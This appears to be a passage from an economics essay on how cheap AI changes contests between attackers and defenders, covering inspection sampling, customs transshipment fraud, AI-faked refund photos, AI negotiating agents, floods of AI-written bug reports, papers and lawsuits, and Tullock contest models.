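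In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how trade suffers when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $4,000. If an inspection can identify the good cars, their owners will sell again, which helps honest sellers as well as buyers.

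Buyers of large shipments usually check only a sample. If 2 percent of the items are defective, each randomly chosen item has a 98 percent chance of being sound. The chance that a sample of 50 contains no defective item is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or 36 percent. Larger samples miss much less:

| Items checked | Chance of finding no defect if 2% are defective | If 0.5% are defective |
|---|---|---|
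| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 37% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.7% |

A larger sample can also make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a seller gains $1,000 if a shipment containing 2 percent rejects passes inspection, and loses $500 if the buyer finds a reject and sends the shipment back. The seller makes an average of $46 by cheating a buyer who checks 50 items, but loses an average of $474 if the buyer checks 200. Cheap machine inspection favors the buyer because it makes larger samples affordable, as Cunningham's theory predicts.

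These figures assume that the inspector recognizes every defect, but people miss some. Judi See's 2012 review for Sandia National Laboratories put typical error rates in visual inspection at 20 to 30 percent. Software can do very well under good conditions. PatchCore, a 2022 method, scored 99.6 percent on MVTec AD, a standard set of photos of factory products, meaning that it almost always rated a defective item as more suspicious than a good one. A harder set from 2025 includes transparent and overlapping objects and changes in lighting. Leading methods averaged below 60 percent on it, but that score used a stricter measure that also requires marking where the defect is.

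An imperfect camera can still save a lot of work. Suppose a shipment of 10,000 items contains 200 defective ones. If the camera catches 90 percent of the defective items and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, it flags 180 defective items and 98 good ones, so a worker rechecks 278 items instead of 10,000.

The buyer's advantage covers only what the test measures. In 2008, Chinese milk suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The standard test estimated protein from nitrogen, so the milk passed. About 300,000 children fell ill and six died. Similarly, if a buyer uses a camera to check shirts for loose threads, the seller has a reason to save money on the dye, and the buyer won't find out until the shirts are washed. Buyers can add a test for each trick only after they learn about it.

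### Where the goods came from

Inspection can't reveal some facts about a product. A factory that makes handbags for a luxury brand can run an extra shift and sell the same bags without permission. Inspectors can't tell these bags from the authorized ones, because the only difference is whether the brand gave permission. Counterfeit medicine is an easier problem, at least for patients, because a laboratory can measure whether a pill contains the right dose of the right drug, which matters more to them than who owns the trademark.

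EU authorities detained 112 million counterfeit items in 2024. Most goods detained at the border arrived by sea, according to the European Commission (2025). By contrast, the World Customs Organization's *E-commerce becoming a primary conduit for global illicit trade* (2026) reports that parcels and post accounted for over 60 percent of the cases customs officers detected involving counterfeit goods, counterfeit medical products and cannabis. These findings can both be right, because a container holding a million items counts as a single case.

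The shift to parcels makes sampling less useful. A buyer who checks 200 items from one factory's shipment can infer a lot about the rest, but a customs officer who opens 200 parcels from 200 senders learns little about the next one. X-ray software can make it cheap to scan every parcel, but it helps only when the contents look wrong.

Lying about where goods were made can be more profitable than counterfeiting them. In illegal transshipment, an exporter sends goods through a country with lower tariffs and declares that they were made there. If the two tariffs differ by 35 percentage points, a false declaration on a $1 million shipment saves $350,000, which can pay for a lot of relabeling and paperwork. In one recent American case, a distributor agreed to pay $54.4 million over allegations that it had passed off Chinese tungsten carbide products as Taiwanese, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's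 *Trade Fraud Task Force Recoveries Hit $1 Billion*. In a larger case, companies paid $549.5 million over allegations that they had declared Chinese aluminum extrusions as finished merchandise. An inspector who opened the container could have seen whether the aluminum was finished merchandise, but not where the tungsten carbide was made.

The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of illegal transshipment into the United States and related trade, from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year. One middle estimate, $75 billion, comes from Exiger, which sells software for tracing supply chains. The highest is a broad measure of trade at risk. The estimates are also hard to interpret because companies have legitimately moved factories out of China to avoid tariffs. Curtis (2026), in *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown*, notes that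 nobody knows how much of the change in trade routes is illicit.

AI can help exporters forge trade documents. Windward, which sells ship-tracking software, warns that AI can produce hundreds of variations of convincing invoices and certificates of origin in seconds. That is plausible, given how well AI writes other documents, but Windward has a commercial interest in raising the alarm and gives no count of forged certificates. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), the US Justice Department's 2026 guide to trade fraud lists 16 types, including false origin and forged safety certificates. Most of these types of fraud were common long before AI.

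Like banks, customs officers can compare a document with facts that the forger doesn't control. If a Vietnamese factory has enough machines to make 5,000 chairs a month and exports 20,000, the invoices are suspicious however good they look. Officers can also compare one country's export records with another's import records. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Chinese figures for exports to the United States and American figures for imports from China differed by $112 billion, though different counting methods can cause part of such a gap.

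US customs is developing a system called the "Detective Border" to make these comparisons automatically. According to Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* (2026), it will look for odd routes, mismatched values and factories that export more than they can make, and will compare X-rays of containers with their declared contents. Exiger's *White House Transshipment Report* (2026) tells importers that customs has already deployed the system, but the White House says it is still in development. Exiger also says the White House report features Exiger's product.

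The Detective Border has no published results yet. Customs found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments in the first 526 days of the second Trump administration, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before. The White House attributes the increase to existing legal powers and doesn't claim that AI caused it. Higher tariffs also gave exporters more reason to cheat, so there were probably more discrepancies to find. The White House concedes that the net effect on transshipment "cannot yet be determined rigorously".

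A 2020 paper by Sundong Kim, Yu-Che Tsai and colleagues gives better evidence that software can choose shipments to inspect well. They trained and tested a model called DATE on five years of import records. About 2 percent of the test shipments were fraudulent, but among the 1 percent that the model rated most suspicious, 93 percent were. Inspecting that 1 percent would have recovered 49 percent of the revenue at stake, compared with about 1 percent for random inspection of the same number. But the model learned from frauds that inspectors had already recognized, mostly false prices. It may do worse against exporters who study what triggers an inspection and adjust their declarations.

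A laboratory can sometimes measure a product's origin directly, and a better-written certificate can't change the result. Cotton plants take up water and minerals that vary from place to place, so the chemical makeup of a shirt can indicate where its cotton grew. US customs uses such tests to enforce a ban on goods from Xinjiang, a Chinese region where the US government says producers use forced labor. In results that became public in 2023, 13 of 86 tests pointed to Xinjiang cotton.

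Such a test works only if the place of origin leaves a trace that survives manufacturing, the laboratory has samples from the places it needs to tell apart, and the seller can't cheaply blend the trace away. Cotton and honey are good candidates, but plastic toys and steel screws usually aren't. A product's legal origin can differ from the origin of its materials. If a factory in Vietnam turns Chinese parts into a new product, the product may legally count as Vietnamese, and no chemical test can show whether the factory did enough work to qualify.

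### Broken goods and glowing reviews

Online sellers often have to judge the condition of goods they have already shipped. For example, a customer complains that a vase arrived broken and sends a photo, and the seller refunds the money without asking for the vase back. The attacker in this case is a customer who uses AI to make an intact vase look broken in the photo. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists other payments that depend on pictures, such as insurance payouts for damaged cars and employers' refunds for expenses.

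Early fakes were sometimes crude. The head of Boll & Branch, an American bedding company, noticed that a tear in a customer's photo didn't look like torn cotton. One of the pictures carried an AI watermark, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026). A search of recent complaints turned up a handful of similar pictures, though the company could count only the fakes it recognized.

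Most figures on AI refund fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. Forter, one of them, stopped a ring that had used AI pictures of "broken" goods to get instant refunds in an $800,000 fraud. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* also reports Forter's finding that returns abuse rose 15 percent in six months. But *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) describes a 15 percent rise in Forter's data as a rise in AI-doctored claims, a much narrower category. Neither version gives the number of claims, so a retailer can't use them to estimate its losses.

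American retailers took back about $849.9 billion of goods in 2025, and roughly 9 percent of that was fraudulent, according to trade figures in Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*. That comes to about $76 billion, but it covers all kinds of returns fraud, including old tricks such as wearing a dress once and sending it back.

Insurers report similar worries. ScamWatchHQ's *The Accident That Never Happened* cites a March 2026 survey by Verisk, which sells fraud detection to insurers. In the survey, 99 percent of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and only 32 percent felt very confident about detecting deepfakes in claims. The first figure shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often each insurer encounters it.

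Instead of relying on a photo, a seller can ask for the item back. If postage and handling cost $12 and a broken item is worth nothing, demanding the return of a $20 vase saves money only when more than 60 percent of claims are fake. For a $200 vase, the threshold is 6 percent. Insurers face the same choice when they decide whether to send someone to look at a car. AI fakes should therefore do the most damage in small claims, where checking costs more than it saves. Sellers can limit the damage by demanding returns only from customers who complain unusually often, though this will inconvenience some honest customers who have been unlucky.

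Fake reviews harm buyers rather than sellers, and AI can reword them until they pass a text filter. Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. The problem is probably large, though Amazon has an interest in looking vigilant.

Platforms do better when they look at which accounts review which products. In 2022, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues studied Amazon products whose sellers they had observed buying fake reviews. These products shared many reviewers, because the sellers recruited from the same groups of paid writers. This overlap accurately identified the sellers who bought reviews, and it costs more to disguise than a review's wording. AI could weaken this defense if sellers used it to run separate accounts for each product, but each account would still need a believable purchase history, which costs money.

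### Letting AI haggle

In bargaining, each side plays both defense and offense, hiding the worst price it would accept while trying to work out the other's. If both sides use AI agents for this, the side with the better agent may capture more of the difference between those two prices.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew the retail price and its owner's budget. The researchers compared prices on 39 deals that every pairing of models completed, using deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, as the baseline. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7 to 14 percent less, or 9.5 percent on average.

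The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because the seller still has to pay for the goods. If the goods cost the seller 70 percent of the usual price, a 9.5 percent price cut removes nearly a third of the profit. Some of the weak models, such as GPT-3.5, were old by 2025, so the gap between agents that people use may be smaller.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell for them in an office marketplace, with a $100 budget each. The company ran the market four times and honored the deals from one run. In two of the runs, it randomly gave about half the participants a small model, Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, or 13 and 12 percent of the average price of about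 $20.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. If customers can't tell that their agent is doing badly, they have little reason to switch. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' initial asking prices. The participants were volunteers from a company that sells both models, and most of the goods were cheap, so larger purchases could turn out differently.

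A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal, though. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both models came from the same company, the more capable one usually got the larger share of the gains. Across companies, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the others, while Google's kept 48 percent. The split depended more on how patient each agent was told to be than on which model it was.

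The weakest models in these negotiations also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-level models and none for the strongest. A few lines of code could reject any unprofitable contract, so a company could fix a cheap agent's worst failures without paying for a better one.

Agents can also get better terms from people and from sellers with fixed habits. In one exercise in *PieArena* (2026), people who bargained against a model won 39.7 percent of the money to be divided, though another exercise found no significant difference. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models buying from simulated suppliers kept 60 to 81 percent of the bargaining range, compared with the 50 percent they would have kept by accepting the first quote. If the range ran from $20 below the first quote to $20 above it, the weakest agent would save its owner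 about $4 and the strongest about $12.

### When more buyers have agents

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to testing a market where every buyer has an agent, although only half the buyers in its simulation got one. AI models played car renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies advertised a low daily rate and made up the difference with a refueling charge and an add-on that customers had to cancel in time. The assistants could cancel the add-on but couldn't refuel the car.

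At first the assistants saved their owners $13.70 a day. After the companies adjusted their prices, the saving fell to $8.70, or about 9 percent of what a renter spent. About $5 of this came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from avoiding taxis, which renters without help sometimes had to take because they never finished booking a car. Renters without assistants paid an average of 38 cents more, too little to distinguish from zero.

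These results can be set beside the losses from having a weaker agent:

| Comparison | Effect on the agent's owner |
|---|---|
| Weaker agent for a buyer (Zhu, Sun and colleagues) | Pays 1–2% more |
| Weaker agent for a seller (Zhu, Sun and colleagues) | Receives 7–14% less |
| Weaker agent for a buyer (Anthropic) | Pays about 12% more |
| Weaker agent for a seller (Anthropic) | Receives about 13% less |
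| Agent instead of none for a renter (Huang and Xiao) | Spends about 9% less |

A buyer may do much better with any agent than with none when the seller posts prices and hides fees. Where people haggle over everything, though, a weak agent could cost the buyer about as much as having no agent does when fees are hidden. The studies used different goods and models, so the comparison is rough. The simulated renters also read the fine print far more often than real people do.

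If every renter had an assistant, the savings from canceled add-ons would probably shrink further, because companies that can't collect a fee from anyone have to charge more for the car. The savings from finished bookings should last, because they don't depend on outwitting the company. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to different players. When players could let AI trade for them, groups gained more in total, and even the players who didn't use it gained 21.6 percent more, because the AI proposed trades that were good for both sides.

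When two people haggle over a bicycle, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. If both upgrade to equally good agents, the price should be about the same as before. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposals to give everyone a basic agent, or to let people's agents deal only with others of similar ability. A basic agent would help people who now have none, but they would still get worse deals than people with better agents.

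Sellers can also keep agents out. In Huang and Xiao's paper, renters assisted by agents canceled the add-on in time on 97 percent of rentals when the company let them cancel online, but on only 13 percent when it required a phone call.

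## Courts, journals and bug reports: sending is cheap and reading is not

In Cunningham's four kinds of contest, the attacker gains by getting something past the defender. But people can also burden an institution without deceiving anyone, by sending more than its staff can read. Attackers do something similar to websites on purpose, flooding them with so many requests that real visitors can't get through. A court or journal can face the same problem when thousands of people each use AI to write one document, even if none of them means any harm.

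Suppose a journal's editors can read 100 submissions a week. If 90 arrive, every author gets a prompt answer. If AI helps people send another 30 a week, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After six months, 520 submissions are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks, even if its author spent two years on it and never used AI. The delay is the same whether the extra 30 are fake, honest but weak, or excellent.

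The editors could spend less time on each submission instead, but then they would make more mistakes. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which less accurate review encourages people to submit even more. Editors can also stop accepting submissions. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did so temporarily in February 2023, when it received five times its usual number of stories, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Shah and Levy's study of American courts.

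In *Adversarial Communication*, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz argues that AI most benefits people who can make someone else check its output. AI makes mistakes that nobody can predict, so someone has to check every result, and he thinks checking often takes as much effort as doing the work. If a report takes four hours to write by hand and four hours to check when AI writes it, a user who checks it saves almost no time, while one who sends it unchecked leaves those four hours of work to the reader. The argument is weak where checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It applies much better to programs that reward people for reporting software flaws.

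### Bug reports

Many software makers pay outsiders a bounty for reporting security flaws. Suppose the bounty is $1,000 and an unchecked AI report has a 1 in 500 chance of earning it. The report is worth $2 on average to its sender and might cost ten cents to produce. If a maintainer needs an hour to assess each report, the project spends an average of 500 hours for every flaw it learns about this way.

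curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had this problem. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to the technology news site LWN, that worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped a little. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security flaw, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026). curl stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

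In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports were no longer a problem. About 15 to 16 percent of reports now identified a real vulnerability, roughly the same share as before the flood of AI-generated reports. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. The maintainers therefore had even more to read, and they also had to fix each real flaw. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026.

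Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money, or AI tools may have improved. Google's experience suggests that better tools aren't enough. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its reward program for open-source software because of a surge in automated reports, most of them invalid. By then, tools at least as good as those Stenberg's reporters used in the spring were available, but Google was still paying for reports. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that Google is directing researchers to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements. Someone who has to supply a working improvement has more reason to check that the problem is real.

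Even if curl could have enforced a ban on AI, the ban would have blocked useful bug reports. When the project ended its rewards, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

### Research papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and AI rewrites of those abstracts, then used it to find each author's first AI-assisted paper. After that, these authors posted more papers than similar authors who hadn't adopted AI, by 36 percent on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (social science).

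These increases may not all be due to AI, because an author who is becoming more productive anyway posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. But the increases differ between groups as they would if AI mainly saved writing time. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, 43 to 89 percent depending on the site, compared with 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers probably come from researchers for whom writing in English had been an obstacle.

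Editors also can no longer use complex writing as a quick sign of a good paper. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 AI conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of the benefit of AI to researchers writing in a second language.

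Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42 percent after ChatGPT's release. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that much of the increase was in manuscripts with heavy AI assistance. Editors were much more likely to reject these without sending them to reviewers, which spares the reviewers but still takes the editors' time.

A large number of correct papers is harder to deal with. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026. Its public list for 2027 shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 program committee members, up from eight. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, which gives the committee's reasons for changing its rules, says AI has made it much easier to make progress on important open problems without understanding them. An author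 might therefore present a valid result and be unable to answer a basic question about it.

Each author may now appear on no more than five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The total exceeded that range even with the limit, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

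Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video is a signal in Spence's sense, because someone who understands the subject can make one more easily. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and all 1,665 would run for about 700 hours. An author could still rehearse an AI-written script, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question. The rule also disadvantages good researchers who speak badly on camera, though authors can ask for an exception.

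### Lawsuits without lawyers

A conference can limit submissions, but American federal courts can't refuse to hear cases just because they have too many, and only Congress can add judges. For decades the difficulty of drafting a complaint kept most people from suing without a lawyer. Shah and Levy counted the cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation:

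| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of federal civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2005–2022 | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Another 29,323 had been filed in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). If that count started in October with the fiscal year, as earlier counts did, the year's total at the same rate would be between 44,000 and 50,000.

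Nearly all of the increase comes from plaintiffs, not defendants. It is concentrated in fields such as civil rights, where a plaintiff mainly has to write a clear account of the facts, and it hardly appears in patent cases, which need an expert throughout. Cases with lawyers on both sides didn't decline. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5 percent of those from 2025 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, but it is hard to think of another cause that began everywhere at once and mainly affected the simplest cases.

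Cases took about as long in 2023–2025 as before the pandemic, with or without lawyers, so the longer waits predicted by the queue example haven't appeared in the data. One reason may be that self-represented cases are still only one in six. But in the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case produced an average of 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, the total per court was up 158 percent. If judges are keeping pace by giving each document less attention, case durations won't show it.

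More people are suing without a lawyer, but few of them win. Before AI, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Levy told MLex that wins are still very rare. Other data cited there suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. If 4 percent still win, the rise from about 20,000 self-represented plaintiffs a year to 39,000 means roughly 800 more winners and 18,000 more losers each year. Whether that is progress depends on how strong the losers' cases were and how much the added suits burden everyone else.

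The other side usually has to pay a lawyer to respond to each filing. One man without a lawyer sued the organizations that manage internet addresses over names such as "a.com". His opponents accused him of filing duplicate motions and using invented citations. The judge dismissed the case and ordered him to pay $66,000 in lawyers' fees, but he has appealed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. But Vera Scanlon, a magistrate judge in New York, also saw benefits. She said self-represented people were submitting better complaints and better-informed responses, though one brief that at first seemed sensible cited cases that didn't exist.

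AI helped immigrants with long-delayed applications for green cards or citizenship go to court in Vermont. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, and nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to order the immigration agency to act on their applications. The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that online guides recommended drafting the complaint with Microsoft Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and filing in Vermont because the court there had a reputation for speed.

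### Who floods whom

In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders distinguish AI that helps more people be heard from AI that makes fraud easier. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to polish a letter to a legislator, and Schneier and Sanders think everyone should have that help. But a lobbyist who uses AI to write a thousand letters from invented citizens is misrepresenting the public. They therefore judge a use of AI by whether it spreads power or concentrates it.

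Their distinction is useful for deciding what to punish, but it doesn't reduce the reading, since a thousand letters from real voters take as long to read as a thousand fakes. Schneier and Sanders accept that submissions will increase and recommend AI tools to help institutions cope. They doubt that any editor or software can keep telling AI writing from human work. The best detectors are currently more accurate on unedited text than that suggests, but rewriting tools can defeat them. Even a perfect detector would be little help to STOC and curl, since both accept good work done with AI.

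Lefkowitz is more pessimistic about what the weaker side gains. He imagines patients using AI to appeal automatically when a health insurer refuses to approve treatment. He thinks this could be justified, but expects the insurer to win eventually because it has more money and sets the rules. The insurer could ignore appeals that look AI-written, or use an unreliable detector as an excuse to reject appeals that people wrote themselves.

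He offers no data, but a made-up example shows how the advantage could move back and forth. Suppose an insurer refuses a $200 claim, and an appeal has an even chance of success. If appealing takes three hours and the patient values each hour at $40, the appeal costs the patient $120 for an average gain of $100, so the patient gives up and the insurer keeps $200. If AI reduces the patient's cost to $10, the patient appeals. The insurer now pays $100 on average, plus, say, $60 for an employee to read the appeal, so it keeps only $40 and has much less reason to refuse a doubtful claim. If AI can read the appeal for $1, the insurer keeps $99.

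The insurer could do even better by having its AI reject every appeal, unless someone outside the company can overrule the rejections. Many American patients have a legal right to an independent review, so Lefkowitz's prediction is less certain where patients have and use that right. But independent reviewers can also be overwhelmed if insurers refuse claims automatically and AI helps every patient contest the refusal.

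Criminal law raises the same question. In 2025 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe asked whether AI lawyers would be swords or shields. He first thought they would be good for justice, then realized he hadn't considered how prosecutors would use them. Suppose a prosecutor's office knows of 300 possible cases a month and has the staff to prepare only 100, probably the most serious ones. If AI lets it prepare all 300, another 200 people face charges. AI may give them a better defense than they could have afforded before, but most would rather not have been charged. But many defendants now plead guilty partly because a trial is expensive. If AI made it cheap to contest every charge, prosecutors and courts could have too much to read.

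### What each remedy costs honest senders

Software can sort submissions before people read them. Suppose the journal with 120 submissions a week gets 90 serious ones and 30 worthless ones, and its software rejects 90 percent of the worthless ones and 2 percent of the serious ones. The editors then have about 91 to read, which they can manage, but the software wrongly rejects about two serious submissions a week. The journal could let rejected authors appeal to a person, though AI makes appeals easy to write too.

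Sorting can also attract more submissions. If faster decisions bring in 15 more papers a week that are correct but dull, the software will pass nearly all of them because it looks for errors, and the editors will have 106 papers to read. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) derives the general result that AI shortens review only if it saves more human work than the additional submissions create.

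Fees work well when honest senders are much more likely to succeed than others. If curl had charged a $5 deposit for each report and returned it for genuine flaws, a sender with one chance in 500 of winning $1,000 would lose about $3 per report on average. A careful reporter with one chance in six would still make more than $160. But a fee can stop a student even if a large company wouldn't notice it. The $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit, which courts can waive for poor people, also didn't prevent the surge in self-represented cases.

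Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares fees with quotas when both give reviewers the same amount to read. Suppose each author has eight papers, with values spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and reviewers can handle an average of two per author. Lawford's formulas give these results:

| Rule | Papers submitted per author | Average value of papers reviewed |
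|---|---|---|
| Quota of two | 2 | 0.83 |
| Fee that burdens everyone equally | 2 on average | 0.88 |
| Fee that burdens half the authors twice as much | 4 on average from one half, none from the other | 0.75 |

The equal fee does slightly better than the quota because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four. When the fee burdens some authors more than others, half the authors submit nothing, not even their best work, while the rest submit papers that a quota would have kept out.

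For a quota to work, authors only need to know which of their own papers are best. Lawford cites evidence that they do, even though they overestimate their chances of acceptance. At one computer science conference, the typical author predicted a 70 percent chance when the actual acceptance rate was about 25 percent. But at another, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

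Quotas are spreading quickly. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and in October it limited each submitter to two a month. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, has capped authors at 20 papers for 2027. Fewer than 0.2 percent of its authors exceeded that the year before, so the cap alone can't do much to reduce ICLR's submissions, which STOC's committee says rose from 20,000 to 60,000. Caps can also be too strict for someone with a backlog of good work. Lawford notes that the journal *California Management Review* introduced fees because its caps had not been enough.

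Relying on reputation has little effect on established people but puts newcomers at a serious disadvantage. ICLR allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review. About 20 percent of its 2026 submissions fit that description. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. Limiting them saves a lot of reading, but ICLR says that many were excellent. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified researcher who didn't do the work. Schneier and Sanders expect magazines that want only human writing to go further and accept work only from authors they trust, which would make it very hard for unknown writers to get started.

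Quotas and bans don't work if people can open new accounts, as curl found, so institutions that use them also need to check identities. ICLR requires every author to have a profile on its submission website. A researcher with a university email address gets one automatically, while one without an institutional address may wait up to two weeks. That is a minor inconvenience for most people if they apply early. An identity check would be a much bigger problem for an employee who wants to report a dangerous flaw in their company's software anonymously.

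## What changes once both sides adjust

When AI makes an attack cheaper, attackers usually attack more, and defenders then change their own spending. Many of the examples so far held one side's response fixed. Economists find where a contest settles by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its own effort alone.

### The simplest contest

The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If side 1 puts in effort *e*₁ and side 2 puts in *e*₂, side 1 wins with probability *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂). The prize is worth *V* to either side, and a unit of effort costs side 1 *c*₁ and side 2 *c*₂. Side 1's average profit is then

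*V* × *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *c*₁*e*₁

Side 1 keeps adding effort until one more unit would bring in only what it costs. Side 2 does the same, so in equilibrium

*V* × *e*₂/(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *c*₁ and *V* × *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *c*₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives *c*₁*e*₁ = *c*₂*e*₂. Both sides therefore spend the same amount of money, but the side with lower costs gets more effort for it. Side 1 wins with probability *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and together the two sides spend 2*Vc*₁*c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)². With a prize of $100, that gives:

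| | Both pay $1 a unit | Both pay $0.50 | Attacker pays $0.25, defender pays $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's effort | 25 | 50 | 64 |
| Defender's effort | 25 | 50 | 16 |
| Attacker's chance of winning | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Total spending | $50 (*V*/2) | $50 (*V*/2) | $32 (0.32*V*) |
| Attacker's average profit | $25 | $25 | $64 |
| Defender's average profit | $25 | $25 | $4 |

When AI halves both sides' costs, each doubles its effort and neither gains anything. Someone who counted only attacks would see twice as many and might conclude that attackers were winning.

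When only the attacker's costs fall, the defender cuts back. If the defender kept its effort at 25, the attacker would put in 75 and win 75 percent of the time, and the defender would spend $25 to keep an average of $25. By cutting its effort to 16, the defender wins less often but comes out $4 ahead. This cut raises the attacker's success rate in this example from 75 to 80 percent, even though total spending is lower than when the sides were evenly matched.

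### Changing the assumptions

The Tullock formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so neither side gains when both efforts grow by the same factor. But in the search for software flaws and the defense of a front, such growth eventually helps the defender. The formula is a better guide to contests that can grow without limit, such as two companies bidding for the same customers.

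The contest also assumes that both sides want the prize equally. If they don't, the odds depend on each side's cost relative to what it has at stake. A company that would lose $400 to an attacker who would gain $100 has an even chance again when the attacker's effort costs a quarter as much. Defenders with a lot to lose can therefore offset a large cost disadvantage if they have the money.

Luck also affects who wins. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) uses a version with an exponent, *r*, that sets how strongly effort decides the outcome. Side 1's chance of winning becomes *c*₂^*r*/(*c*₁^*r* + *c*₂^*r*). If *r* is one half, an attacker with a fourfold cost advantage wins 67 percent of the time instead of 80.

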